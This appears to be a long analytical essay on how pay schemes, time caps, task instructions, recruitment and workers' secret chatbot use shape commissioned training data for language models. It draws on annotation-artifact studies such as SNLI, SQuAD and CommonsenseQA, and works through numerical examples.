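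A bonus also needs a rule for deciding who has earned it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses a contract that pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus if the worker passes a test made up of golden questions, which are items whose answers the company already knows. Suppose a careful worker gets 90% of them right and a hasty one gets 60%. On a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight, the careful worker would pass 93% of the time and the hasty one 17%, and a longer test would separate them better.

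Golden questions work best for tasks with known answers, though, and buyers often commission data because they don't have the answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing payments for studies of people making decisions with AI, suggests offering bonuses for in-depth explanations when reasoning matters. But someone has to judge depth, and if reviewers use length as a guide, the multitask model predicts longer explanations, whether or not workers have thought harder.

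All this evidence comes from small jobs, most of which paid a few cents or dollars. It shows that incentives can change both the quantity and quality of work, but we can't infer from it how a surgeon paid by the hour would react to a bonus.

### What shortcuts do to data and models

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, traced workers' shortcuts into a dataset and then into models. They asked 73 Mechanical Turk workers to read short Wikipedia passages and write a difficult four-option multiple-choice question about each. The workers wrote 1,225 questions. A qualifying round had screened out people who wrote invalid questions but did not test for quality, so the study covers work that a buyer might well accept.

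The researchers recorded keystrokes and the time spent on each question, leaving out time away from the screen. They then looked for six signs of low effort:

- The worker spent little time on the question.
- The worker typed little, or wrote a short question.
- The correct answer was the first option.
- The answer came from the first or last sentence of the passage.
- The worker used similar wording in question after question.
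- The worker copied long stretches of the passage.

One such question is weak evidence, since the correct answer has to be placed somewhere. Malaviya and colleagues therefore averaged each sign over all of a worker's questions. They also combined the signs into a single score, using a standard statistical method that finds the main pattern across several measurements.

As a check on whether these habits were related to quick thinking, forty-nine workers completed versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. Several of the signs correlated moderately with the test scores, and the combined score correlated most strongly. Because the test measures a general tendency, it can't show that a particular worker took a shortcut on a particular question.

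Malaviya and colleagues then used partial-input tests to see whether shortcuts made questions easier. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in these tests.

| What the model could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question and options, but no passage | 42.4% |
| Passage and options, but no question | 59.5% |
| First and last sentences of the passage only | 56.0% |
| Simple measures of word overlap | 42.3% |

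One of the researchers answered the questions after seeing each passage for only 30 seconds and got 79.8% right. The models did best on questions written by the workers who showed the strongest signs of taking shortcuts. Those questions were more often invalid and relied more on matching words and on information stated outright in the passage. Other workers' questions more often required combining several sentences or making an inference. A test on 1,982 questions from another project gave similar results for every sign except the use of first and last sentences.

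Working time and the amount of writing only weakly predicted how easily the restricted models could answer a worker's questions. Repetition and copying predicted this better, so a buyer who records only time is missing the more useful measures. Some workers may be quick because they are good at the job, and others may spend a long time rearranging a sentence from the passage.

Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions from the third of workers who took the most shortcuts, and tested them on the other workers' questions. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers.

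| Sign used to choose the workers | Trained on shortcut-takers | Trained on random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Little writing | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Correct answer first | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| First or last sentence | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Repeated wording | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Copying | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| All signs combined | 83.4% | 86.9% |

Accuracy fell by about three points or more in five of the seven comparisons. Poorer training data may explain only part of the drop, because the models trained on the shortcut-takers' questions were tested on questions by more careful workers, which are harder. Testing every model on the same questions would have separated these effects. The training sets were also small, at 332 to 415 questions.

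The study did not vary pay or time limits, so it shows what low-effort work looks like and its effects, but not what causes it. The researchers found no significant correlation between low-effort work and the length or difficulty of the passages, or the number of questions a worker had already written. Workers were supposed to write at most 32 questions each, which may have been too few to show fatigue.

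### Two payment schemes

Two projects published their pay rates in unusual detail. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of over 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries, used to evaluate models rather than train them. Contributors mainly found and extracted existing questions, and could choose between payment and co-authorship of the paper. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid people to help produce detailed descriptions of short videos, most of which were used for training.

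| | Romanou and colleagues | Cen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of payment | One question with its answer | A set of 10 videos with 50 captions |
| Base pay | $0.50 to $0.70 | $30 |
| Effect of volume | The rate rises up to 2,000 questions; after that, each extra 1,000 earns $50 | The rate stays the same |
| Effect of accuracy | None in the payment formula | A $5 bonus, or a deduction of $5 to $15 |
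| Other bonuses | Manual extraction; variety of subjects | Promotion to reviewer |
| Checking | Native speakers review the questions | Reviewers check captions; managers make random checks |

In the exam scheme, pay jumps at certain thresholds because the higher rate applies to the whole contribution. Before bonuses, 500 questions earn $250 and 501 earn $300.60, so someone with 480 has a good reason to add another 21, even weak ones. After 2,000 questions, the rate drops from 70 cents to 5 cents a question, which removes most of the incentive to add more.

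Paying by volume is less risky here than for original writing because examiners had already written the questions, and native speakers could compare each extracted question with its source. The scheme may still influence which exams people choose, since a long multiple-choice paper earns more than a short one. The bonus for variety works against this, but it adds only 5% for one or two subjects and 10% for more. A bad question that got through would distort the models' measured scores but not directly teach them anything.

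The caption project spent more of its money on preparation. Over 600 people applied, about 20 became caption writers, and about eight of them became reviewers. New workers usually needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on test questions. Cen and colleagues say this training was their largest single cost and the main reason they limited the first release to about 4,000 videos.

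The accuracy payments alone would not prevent shortcuts. Each video took about 15 minutes, so a set of ten took two and a half hours. A worker who earned the bonus made $35, or $14 an hour. A worker who finished the set in a third of the time and received the largest deduction would make $15 in 50 minutes, or $18 an hour. However, workers with consistently low accuracy risked being stopped and sent for more training, and they lost the chance of promotion. These longer-term losses probably mattered more than the deduction.

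Reviewers earned $15 for a set that was already accurate and up to $35 for one full of mistakes. This gave them a reason to look closely, but also to report errors that weren't there. Caption writers could appeal to a manager, and managers made reviewers redo a batch if a random check found major problems. Three such incidents led to suspension.

Cen and colleagues measured the effect of the second check by training models on the workers' corrections before and after review. A model trained on reviewed corrections scored 18.2 on a measure of word overlap with the reference captions, compared with 14.8 without review. Accuracy at telling a corrected caption from the original draft was 89.8% with review and 73.1% without. Review made the training data more useful for this test, but the test captions had gone through the same review, which will have favoured the model trained on reviewed corrections.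 The comparison also can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of having a second trained person look at the captions.

### Time caps and unpaid minutes

A cap on paid time affects effort even if reviewers never reject anything. Suppose a project pays $20 an hour for up to 30 minutes per item and nothing after that. If an item needs 45 minutes, a worker who finishes it properly earns $13.33 an hour, while one who stops at the limit still earns $20 an hour. The cap costs careful workers the most on the hardest items, where their care is most useful.

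The evidence for rules like this is testimony from workers, which can't show how many projects have them or how much they change the data. *Counting on Consensus* cites research on annotation more generally that supports part of this testimony. Completion times vary so widely that flat payments can leave some people with very low hourly wages, and strict limits on viewing time reduce performance and satisfaction. People also give less consistent answers when they get tired during long sessions without breaks.

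Time caps can also make a supplier's time records misleading. A worker might read the material before starting the timer, or stop it and finish the answer unpaid. A worker paid by the hour who finishes early may let the timer run. The records could then show nearly everyone taking just under 30 minutes, and the buyer would conclude that 30 minutes was about right.

### Workers who secretly use AI

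Chatbots have made shortcuts faster. If a worker can generate an answer and tidy it up in five minutes, the $10 item earns $120 an hour before rejections, and the shortcut pays better than doing the work properly unless reviewers catch more than five sixths of such answers. These answers are also usually fluent and complete, so reviewers may be less likely to object to them than to a person's hurried notes.

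The best-known estimate of how many paid workers use language models for their tasks is from 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West put the share at 33% to 46% for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk. They combined keystroke records with a classifier trained to distinguish human summaries from model-written ones. The task was small and easy to give to a chatbot, and models and working practices have changed a great deal since, so the estimate can't be used for the share of specialists who use AI in 2026.

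Any such estimate depends heavily on the detector. Let *u* be the share of answers written with AI, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of human answers that it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is *su* + *f*(1 − *u*), so

*u* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If a detector flags 20% of all answers, and it catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, then 20% of the answers came from AI. But workers may edit chatbot text enough that the detector catches only 40% of the AI-written answers. In that case, 43% of the answers came from AI. A researcher who measured the detection rate on unedited chatbot text would still estimate 20%.

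A flag is also weak evidence that a particular worker used AI. With the original settings, one in five flagged answers would be a person's own work. If only 2% of answers came from AI, about three quarters of flagged answers would be a person's own work. Style guides probably make false flags more common, because a person who writes neutral bullet points with a standard closing line can sound much like a chatbot. Keystroke records avoid this problem, but pasted text may come from the worker's own notes, and a cheat can retype an answer from another screen.

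Checking whether workers agree may not expose AI use either. Romanou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to sort exam questions by the kind of regional knowledge they required, then had two people sort a sample of 100. The people agreed with each other on 76% of the questions, and the model agreed with them on an average of 79.5%. On a job like this, a worker who secretly pasted in the model's labels would look normal or slightly better than normal.

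This also means that secret AI use does not always make data worse. On some tasks the model may be as accurate as the worker. The buyer still doesn't get what it paid for, which was information from a source other than an existing model. If *h* is the distribution of answers that people would have written and *m*₀ is that of the chatbot they use, the dataset follows

*q* = (1 − *u*)*h* + *um*₀

and fine-tuning pulls the new model towards that mixture. Suppose people would mention the missing liability cap in 60% of answers and the chatbot in 20%. If workers take 40% of the answers from the chatbot, only 44% of the dataset will mention the cap. The chatbot's favourite phrases and ways of organising an answer will enter the data in the same way.

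Shared errors are harder to remove than individual ones. If three people each have a 20% chance of getting a question wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three submit the same answer from a chatbot that has the same error rate, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the answer look reliable.

The caption project provides some evidence of what is lost when AI replaces a worker's judgment. The project used AI openly, as part of its design. A model drafted each caption, a trained person wrote a correction, and the model used it to revise the caption. Cen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, watch the video and write the corrections, then trained another model on the results. That model distinguished corrected captions from drafts 62.0% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the one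 trained on reviewed human corrections and 73.1% for the one trained on human corrections before review. The test was also human-made, which somewhat favours the human corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model, and models like it were known to struggle with fine visual details such as left and right, so the gap could be much smaller on a writing task or with a newer model.

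## How instructions and recruitment narrow the data

Data can be distorted even if the buyer catches every shortcut and every pasted chatbot answer. Careful workers follow the brief, imitate its examples, fall into their own habits of phrasing, and write only about what the buyer ordered. The dataset can therefore cover only a narrow part of the task even when every item is correct.

Most experiments on this problem date from 2016 to 2022 and involve short items, usually written by crowd workers. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, but researchers mainly used the older models to detect patterns in the data, and a pattern that even a weak model can detect does exist in the data.

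### How "not" comes to signal a contradiction

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, crowd workers were shown a photo caption and asked to write three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI (2018) used the same method with premises from more varied texts.

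One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. To write a true sentence, a worker can drop details and say that there are at least three people on the dock. To write one that might be true, the worker can add a motive, such as providing for her family. The easiest way to write a false sentence is to deny something, for example that she is taking money for the sticks. All three are good answers, but a worker who writes hundreds of them will reuse the same methods, and so will other workers.

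Suppose 12 of every 100 contradictions contain a negation such as "not" or "nobody", compared with 2 of every 100 hypotheses of each of the other two kinds. In a set with 100 of each kind, 12 of the 16 hypotheses with a negation are contradictions. A model that has learned this pattern can answer "contradiction" for every hypothesis with a negation and be right in 75% of those cases without using the caption.

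These numbers are invented, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in both datasets (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). They ran a partial-input test, training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone.

| Test set | Always giving the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% |
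| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The middle column matters because a model can be right a third of the time by chance. If a share *k* of the examples give the answer away, and the classifier is right at the chance rate *b* on the others, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*. That makes *k* about 50% for SNLI and 29% for the first MultiNLI test set. Real clues are less clear-cut, but *k* is a better guide to their extent than raw accuracy.

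Negation was only one clue, and no single word was very common. Hypotheses that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added reasons and purposes. True hypotheses were often shortened captions. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

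Gururangan and colleagues then tested stronger models that were given both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. It had learned something about comparing sentences, since 72.7% is far above the third expected by chance, but its overall accuracy of 86.5% made it look better than it was. Some of the gap may instead come from disputable labels, which could be more common among the examples the classifier got wrong.

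Other datasets have similar problems. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on datasets, describes models that did well at reading comprehension and judging arguments when given only part of the input. In one study, models could still answer reading questions after researchers had scrambled the words. The survey attributes many of these problems to task design and vague instructions to workers.

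### How the task changes a person's style

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, were able to separate the task's effect on clues like these from the odd habits of a few workers. They used a dataset in which workers read the first four sentences of a short story and wrote two alternative endings, each one sentence long. One ending fitted the story and the other didn't, but both had to make sense when read alone. Because the same person wrote both, differences between people could not explain a difference between the endings.

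Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as sentence length and common sequences of letters. Given one ending at a time and none of the story, it told fitting endings from unfitting ones 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it could compare the two endings of each pair, it chose correctly 72.4% of the time, close to the best published result for systems meant to understand the stories. Unfitting endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates".

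Nine simple methods had all scored close to chance on this dataset in its makers' earlier tests, so the makers had good reason to think that solving the task required understanding the story. But a dataset that passes a set of checks may still contain clues that nobody thought to check for.

The classifier also distinguished the fitting endings from those of complete five-sentence stories, with 68.5% accuracy. People who wrote a whole story used an average of 11 words in the final sentence, while those who completed someone else's used 8.75. This comparison is less controlled, because different people wrote the two kinds of ending and the endings written for someone else's story had to pass an extra round of ratings.

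The result suggests a risk for developers who pay workers to write a good answer and a deliberately bad one for comparison. A model could learn to recognise the style of deliberate mistakes, which may have little in common with honest mistakes.

### Copying the examples in the brief

SNLI's instructions included a worked example about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with true sentences in the finished dataset. The example of a sentence that might be true gave the dogs a purpose, and many of the workers' sentences later gave people a purpose too.

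In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested whether workers repeat patterns from the examples in their instructions. They studied 14 datasets, most of them collections of questions. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, 73% of the examples and about 60% of the workers' questions followed the pattern, though the shares varied widely between datasets.

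| Dataset and subject | Pattern | Share of examples in the instructions | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, how long events last | "How long did…" | 100% | 87.6% |
| ClariQ, clarifying a request | "Are you…", "Would you…" | 72.2% | 89% |
| DROP, arithmetic on a passage | "How many yards…", "How many points…" | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref, who or what a phrase refers to | "What is the name…" | 36.4% | 60% |
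| MultiRC, combining several sentences | "What did…", "What was…" | 14.3% | 41.5% |

These figures alone can't prove that workers copied the examples. "What was" is an ordinary way to begin a question in English, and a designer who wants typical examples will choose wording that people would have used anyway. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about duration when the students had seen examples and 38% when they hadn't. For Quoref's pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. Both differences are large, but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants. Part of the pattern also comes from the task itself, since "How long" was common even without examples.

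Giving workers more examples broadens the data only if the examples differ from one another. ClariQ's instructions had 18 examples, more than twice the average, yet the pattern appeared even more often in what its workers wrote than in the instructions.

Parmar and colleagues also tested how this narrowing affects a model. A model trained only on DROP's "how many" questions scored 75.7 on questions of that kind and 31.8 on others. When trained on the whole dataset, it scored 76 and 78.9. The whole dataset was 60% larger, but the extra examples hardly changed the first score, so their variety probably explains the improvement on other questions. A model that has only seen questions about quantities may never have learned to answer with a name.

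### A few people write most of the examples

Many projects, like the one that collected video captions, test applicants and then give most of the work to those who do it best. This raises the quality of each item, but a large part of the data then reflects the habits of a handful of people.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets for which they knew who wrote each example. If author *i* wrote a share *s*ᵢ of a dataset, the chance that two random examples have the same author is the sum of the squared shares, Σ*s*ᵢ². The effective number of authors is 1/Σ*s*ᵢ², which is how many equally productive people would give the same chance. The last column below is an upper limit on this number, calculated from the five largest shares by assuming that everyone else contributed equally.

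| Dataset | Examples | Authors | Written by the top five | Effective number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 67 |
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 12 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 10 |

CommonsenseQA's 132 authors therefore provided no more variety, by this measure, than ten people who had each written a tenth of it.

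Geva and colleagues first tested whether a model could identify who wrote an example. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI writers. Giving the model each writer's identity also raised its accuracy, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, for example, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was too small to rule out chance.

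Researchers usually divide a dataset at random, so the same people's examples end up in both the training set and the test set. A model can then do well partly because it has learned how those people write. To prevent this, Geva and colleagues put every example by certain authors in the test set and trained the model on examples by the others.

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points for all five groups of unseen authors. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it fell for some groups and rose for others. A fall could mean that the new authors wrote harder questions, so the researchers took the most productive authors one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that author's examples into the training set, keeping its size unchanged. Accuracy on the rest of the author's examples rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the examples had been hard mainly because the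 author was unfamiliar. The same step made little difference for MultiNLI, which is much larger and less dependent on a few people.

Geva and colleagues recommend always testing on examples from authors who wrote none of the training data. This gives a more accurate score but doesn't broaden the training data. Such a test also can't reveal habits that all the authors share. If everyone has read the same instructions, the unseen authors will probably begin their questions with "how long" too.

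Recruitment rules can also create shared habits. SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, was limited to workers in the United States or Canada who had completed at least 1,000 jobs on Mechanical Turk, with 97% of their work approved. Such workers are reliable, but also practised at producing what requesters accept. Who gets recruited may also affect the opinions a model expresses.

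### Questions from people who already know the answer

The brief also determines what workers write about. Workers on *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) each had about four minutes to write up to five questions about a paragraph, or about 48 seconds per question if they wrote all five. They marked each answer in the paragraph. The instructions encouraged them to ask hard questions in their own words, and the software disabled copying and pasting.

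People who use a search engine, however, don't know the answer or which page contains it. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues collected queries that people had typed into Google and paid about 50 annotators to look for the answers on Wikipedia pages. One person had asked whether you can make and receive calls in airplane mode. By contrast, a SQuAD question about which AAA auto club besides the Automobile Club of Southern California "chose to simplify the divide" hardly makes sense to anyone who hasn't read the paragraph.

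Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) showed in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* that the difference can change which system looks better. They compared two ways of finding a useful passage in Wikipedia. One ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and the other learns to match questions with passages that may use different words. The figures are percentages of questions each system answered correctly.

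| Questions | Did the writer know the answer? | Matching words | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Despite the instructions, SQuAD's questions share many words with the paragraphs that answer them. A developer who tested only on SQuAD would therefore have chosen word matching, which did worse on all three sets of questions from people who wanted to know the answers.

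The size of the SQuAD gap is misleading, though, because all the dataset's questions come from 536 articles, which makes it poorly suited to training a search system. On the questions that Lee and colleagues used during development, word matching was only slightly ahead, at 28.1 to 26.5. TriviaQA's questions came from quizzes on the web, and nobody had commissioned them as training data, so the writers' knowledge of the answers seems to matter more here than whether a data buyer paid them.

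Natural Questions is also a skewed sample of what people want to know. It includes only queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short time, and its filters excluded most questions beginning with "how to". A Wikipedia page also had to appear among the top five search results. Annotators then rejected 14% of the remaining questions as bad, a category that included ambiguous questions and requests for opinions. The dataset is therefore unlikely to include requests for advice on, for example, a family quarrel.

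### From search queries to chatbot prompts

Commissioned prompts for chatbots may have the same weakness as SQuAD's questions. On Katya's project at Mercor, the same person made up the question and wrote the ideal answer, so they could leave out anything they couldn't answer and include every detail the answer needed. In the contract example, a worker who plans to discuss the liability cap will probably mention it in the question, while a real client may not know the contract has one. This is an inference from the search studies, which did not test chatbots.

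The mix of tasks can also differ. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the data used to fine-tune a family of Polish language models. Of the examples that people wrote, 43% were questions about knowledge, 25% were requests to write something, 6% were programming tasks, 6% involved extracting information, and 4% were conversation.

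Judging whether this mix is right requires comparing it with what people ask the finished models, and the best evidence of that would be logs of real conversations. Outsiders can seldom make the comparison because developers usually keep their fine-tuning data private, as Pęzik and colleagues point out.

A developer with data on real use could correct the mix by giving each type of task a weight of *p*ₖ/*q*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is its share of real use and *q*ₖ its share of the training data. If conversation made up 20% of use and 4% of the training data, each conversation example would count five times. But so would the habits of the people who wrote those examples, and weighting can't help with types of request that nobody wrote. Counting types also misses differences within a type, such as how much a user leaves unsaid.

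Pęzik and colleagues began with single questions and answers, but found that these did not cover cases where a person needs several turns to explain what they want. They later added over 3,500 dialogues, averaging about 12 turns, partly by having people talk to early versions of the models and correct the replies.

Chatbot logs are biased too, because people stop asking for things that the chatbot does badly. A developer who copies its logs will therefore collect more of what the model can already do. The logs also contain nothing from people who don't use the product.

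### Why easy tasks crowd out hard ones

Buyers have practical reasons to order tasks that are easy to describe and check. Rajpurkar and colleagues required every answer to be a stretch of text from the paragraph, partly because such answers are easier to evaluate than free writing. Lee and colleagues dropped answers longer than five tokens from their version of Natural Questions. Both choices make sense for measuring accuracy, but they exclude questions that need an explanation.

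Cost also narrows the data. Suppose a factual question costs $2 to write and 50 cents to check, while a piece of contract advice costs $40 to write and $60 to check, because the checker must be another lawyer. A buyer who spends $10,000 on each gets 4,000 factual questions and 100 pieces of advice. If the buyer then keeps only items the checkers agree on, 90% of the factual questions might remain but only half of the advice. The final data would contain 72 factual questions for every piece of advice, although the buyer spent the same amount on both.

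Using existing datasets is even cheaper. About 44% of the examples in the PLLuM training set came from older collections of labelled text, which the project turned into questions and answers with handwritten templates. Templates produce a lot of data quickly, but the data is repetitive and can make a model less fluent in conversation, so the project normally took no more than 1,000 examples from any one source.

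Older crowdsourced data can also enter new models this way. Pęzik and colleagues adapted several thousand of their human-written examples from open datasets, and found that many were simplistic or wrong and needed correcting. Correction removes the errors but may leave the original writers' choice of subjects and ways of asking unchanged.

### Attempts to broaden the data

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples, and watching for repeated patterns during collection. Their experiment suggests that leaving out examples also helps, but workers then have less guidance on what the buyer wants. Telling people to avoid a habit is not always enough. SQuAD's workers borrowed wording from the paragraphs they were given, despite a reminder above each paragraph not to.

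Another approach is to repair the dataset afterwards, which is difficult because the examples are individually correct and the problem is their proportions. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, the word would then appear mostly in the other two kinds of hypothesis and become a clue for them. Deleting easy examples can also remove useful knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

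Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, therefore kept all the examples and changed how much each one counted. The weight is

*w* = 1 / P(*y* | *h*)

where P(*y* | *h*) is the probability of the label *y* given the hypothesis *h* alone. Among the 16 sentences with a negation in the earlier example, each of the 12 contradictions has a probability of 0.75 and gets a weight of 1.33, for a total of 16. The two sentences of each other kind have a probability of 0.125 and a weight of 8, so they also total 16, and "not" no longer favours any label.

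The table gives results for the settings where a model given only the hypothesis did little better than chance. For SICK and JOCI, software paired the sentences and people only judged how they were related.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 87.0% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 52.1% | 52.7% |
| SNLI | JOCI | 45.6% | 46.2% |
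| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| MultiNLI | JOCI | 41.2% | 48.6% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points on the datasets that workers had written to order, where the clues still helped. On the other two, three of the four gains were below one point. A milder weighting, which left some of the clues in place, did better in all eight comparisons. The stronger weights may therefore have reduced accuracy partly by suppressing useful information. The clues from SNLI and MultiNLI also helped somewhat to predict labels in SICK, although nobody had written its hypotheses to fit a label. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such patterns are faults in the data or partly a natural feature of language.

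Automatic filtering has had better results. Paullada and colleagues describe AFLite, a program that finds examples a model can answer from clues people don't easily notice. In one study, models trained on the filtered data did better on data from elsewhere. Researchers made another dataset, VQA-CP, by redistributing a set of image questions between training and testing so that models could no longer rely on the old clues, but Paullada and colleagues warn that the new version has misleading clues of its own.

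In adversarial collection, a worker writes an example, a model tries to answer it, and the project keeps the example only if the model fails. Workers then can't rely on a clue that the model has already learned. However, the dataset comes to reflect that model's weaknesses, and faulty examples are especially likely to be kept. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and the model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. The project keeps 98 sound questions and, if the model's answer never matches the wrong reference, all 20 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 2% to 17%, so the project needs more checking.

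People can also learn to write trick questions in a recognisable way. After researchers fooled SQuAD systems by adding irrelevant sentences to the paragraphs, a second version of the dataset added questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a system can spot such questions with little reasoning, because somebody wrote them to be unanswerable. They consider it harder to decide whether a page answers a question someone really asked.

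### Workers who learn to write like a chatbot

When SNLI and SQuAD were studied, workers had no familiar example of how an AI system should sound. Pęzik and colleagues observe that people who write instruction data now have to learn the style of chatbot responses, which has become a recognisable variety of language. A buyer who pays for human writing may therefore get text that resembles a chatbot's, even if no worker uses AI.

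This mattered especially to the PLLuM project, which wanted its models to write natural Polish. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of an email in the style of OpenAI's GPT-4 that asks a professor for an appointment. It opens with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you well", which sounds odd in Polish, and it follows English punctuation rules. The emails by Polish speakers in the project's pretraining data were not a reliable guide either, because they often had nonstandard spelling and inconsistent punctuation.

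The project's early models switched between the two conventions. According to Pęzik and colleagues, fewer than 100 carefully written emails were enough to make the models follow the Polish one. They observed this during development, without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a small set of commissioned examples can teach a model to follow one convention even when a much larger body of natural text is inconsistent. If the instructions for those emails had contained a mistaken rule, the models might have learned it just as easily.

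## Effects on what a trained model can do

The handwritten Polish emails changed how the PLLuM models laid out a message, but the models could already write emails. Shallow contract answers might likewise change only a model's headings and tone, or they might make the model worse at assessing contracts. The result depends on what the model learned beforehand and on what training follows.

### Three ways to use the same data

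Suppose a developer trained a model from scratch on nothing but 20-minute answers about contract clauses. The model could be right more often than a typical worker. If 60% of workers read a clause correctly and the others make a variety of mistakes, the correct reading becomes the model's most probable answer. But the model couldn't learn to do something that every worker left out, such as considering the rest of the contract, because it would have no other source of law, or even of English.

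Commissioned text is too scarce to train a general language model on it alone. The classifiers in the SNLI study came closer to this, because they had little training before the SNLI dataset. This may be one reason they relied so much on its annotation artifacts.

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already read many kinds of writing. In a simplified picture, the model mixes two ways of answering, that of a careful adviser (with weight *w*₁) and that of a template writer (with weight *w*₂). If each example is *L* times as probable under the template as under the careful approach, *n* examples change the odds to

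(*w*₂ / *w*₁) × *L*ⁿ

With *L* at 1.2 and starting odds of 1 to 99, 50 examples bring the odds to about 92 to 1 in favour of the template. Real training is messier, but this calculation suggests why fewer than 100 emails could establish a convention. In this case the data has selected a style without removing the model's ability to answer carefully. A different prompt may bring the careful answers back, but a user who never tries one still gets shallow answers.

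A developer can also use commissioned data only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If *π*₀ is that starting model, *r* is the score and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

*π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

Training on scores can remove a habit that lowers the score, because a high-scoring answer can become likely even if it started out unlikely. If two answers score the same, their relative probability stays what it was after training on the demonstrations, so a closing line learned from the demonstrations will remain if it doesn't lower the score.

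Rare behaviour may also disappear, because training can only reward what the model tries. If a model abandons a failing approach in 5% of attempts, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one example. If the demonstrations have reduced that rate to 0.1%, the chance is below 2%.

Three mechanisms could do more than change a model's style. They predict different results depending on how closely a test resembles the training data.

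| What training passes on | On tests built like the data | On tests built differently |
|---|---|---|
| The surface of expert answers | High scores, especially if graders reward fluency and format | Little gain, or a loss, where the judgment has to be right |
| Claims that the writer knew but the model does not | Correct answers to questions it has memorised, and confident errors on new ones | More false claims about obscure subjects, and too few refusals |
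| Finished answers without the search behind them | Good results on short or routine problems | A sharp fall on long problems where the first approach fails |

### Copying the surface of expert answers

Fine-tuning gives every token in an answer equal weight, and most tokens reflect the writer's style more than their judgment. In a hypothetical 40-token reply, only one token might show whether the writer agrees or disagrees. A model that guesses this token at random loses about 0.7 in log-probability compared with a model that always gets it right. Copying the writer's tone might gain 0.05 on each of the other 39 tokens, or almost 2 in total. This difference may explain why a model can improve quickly at imitation while learning little about what people think.

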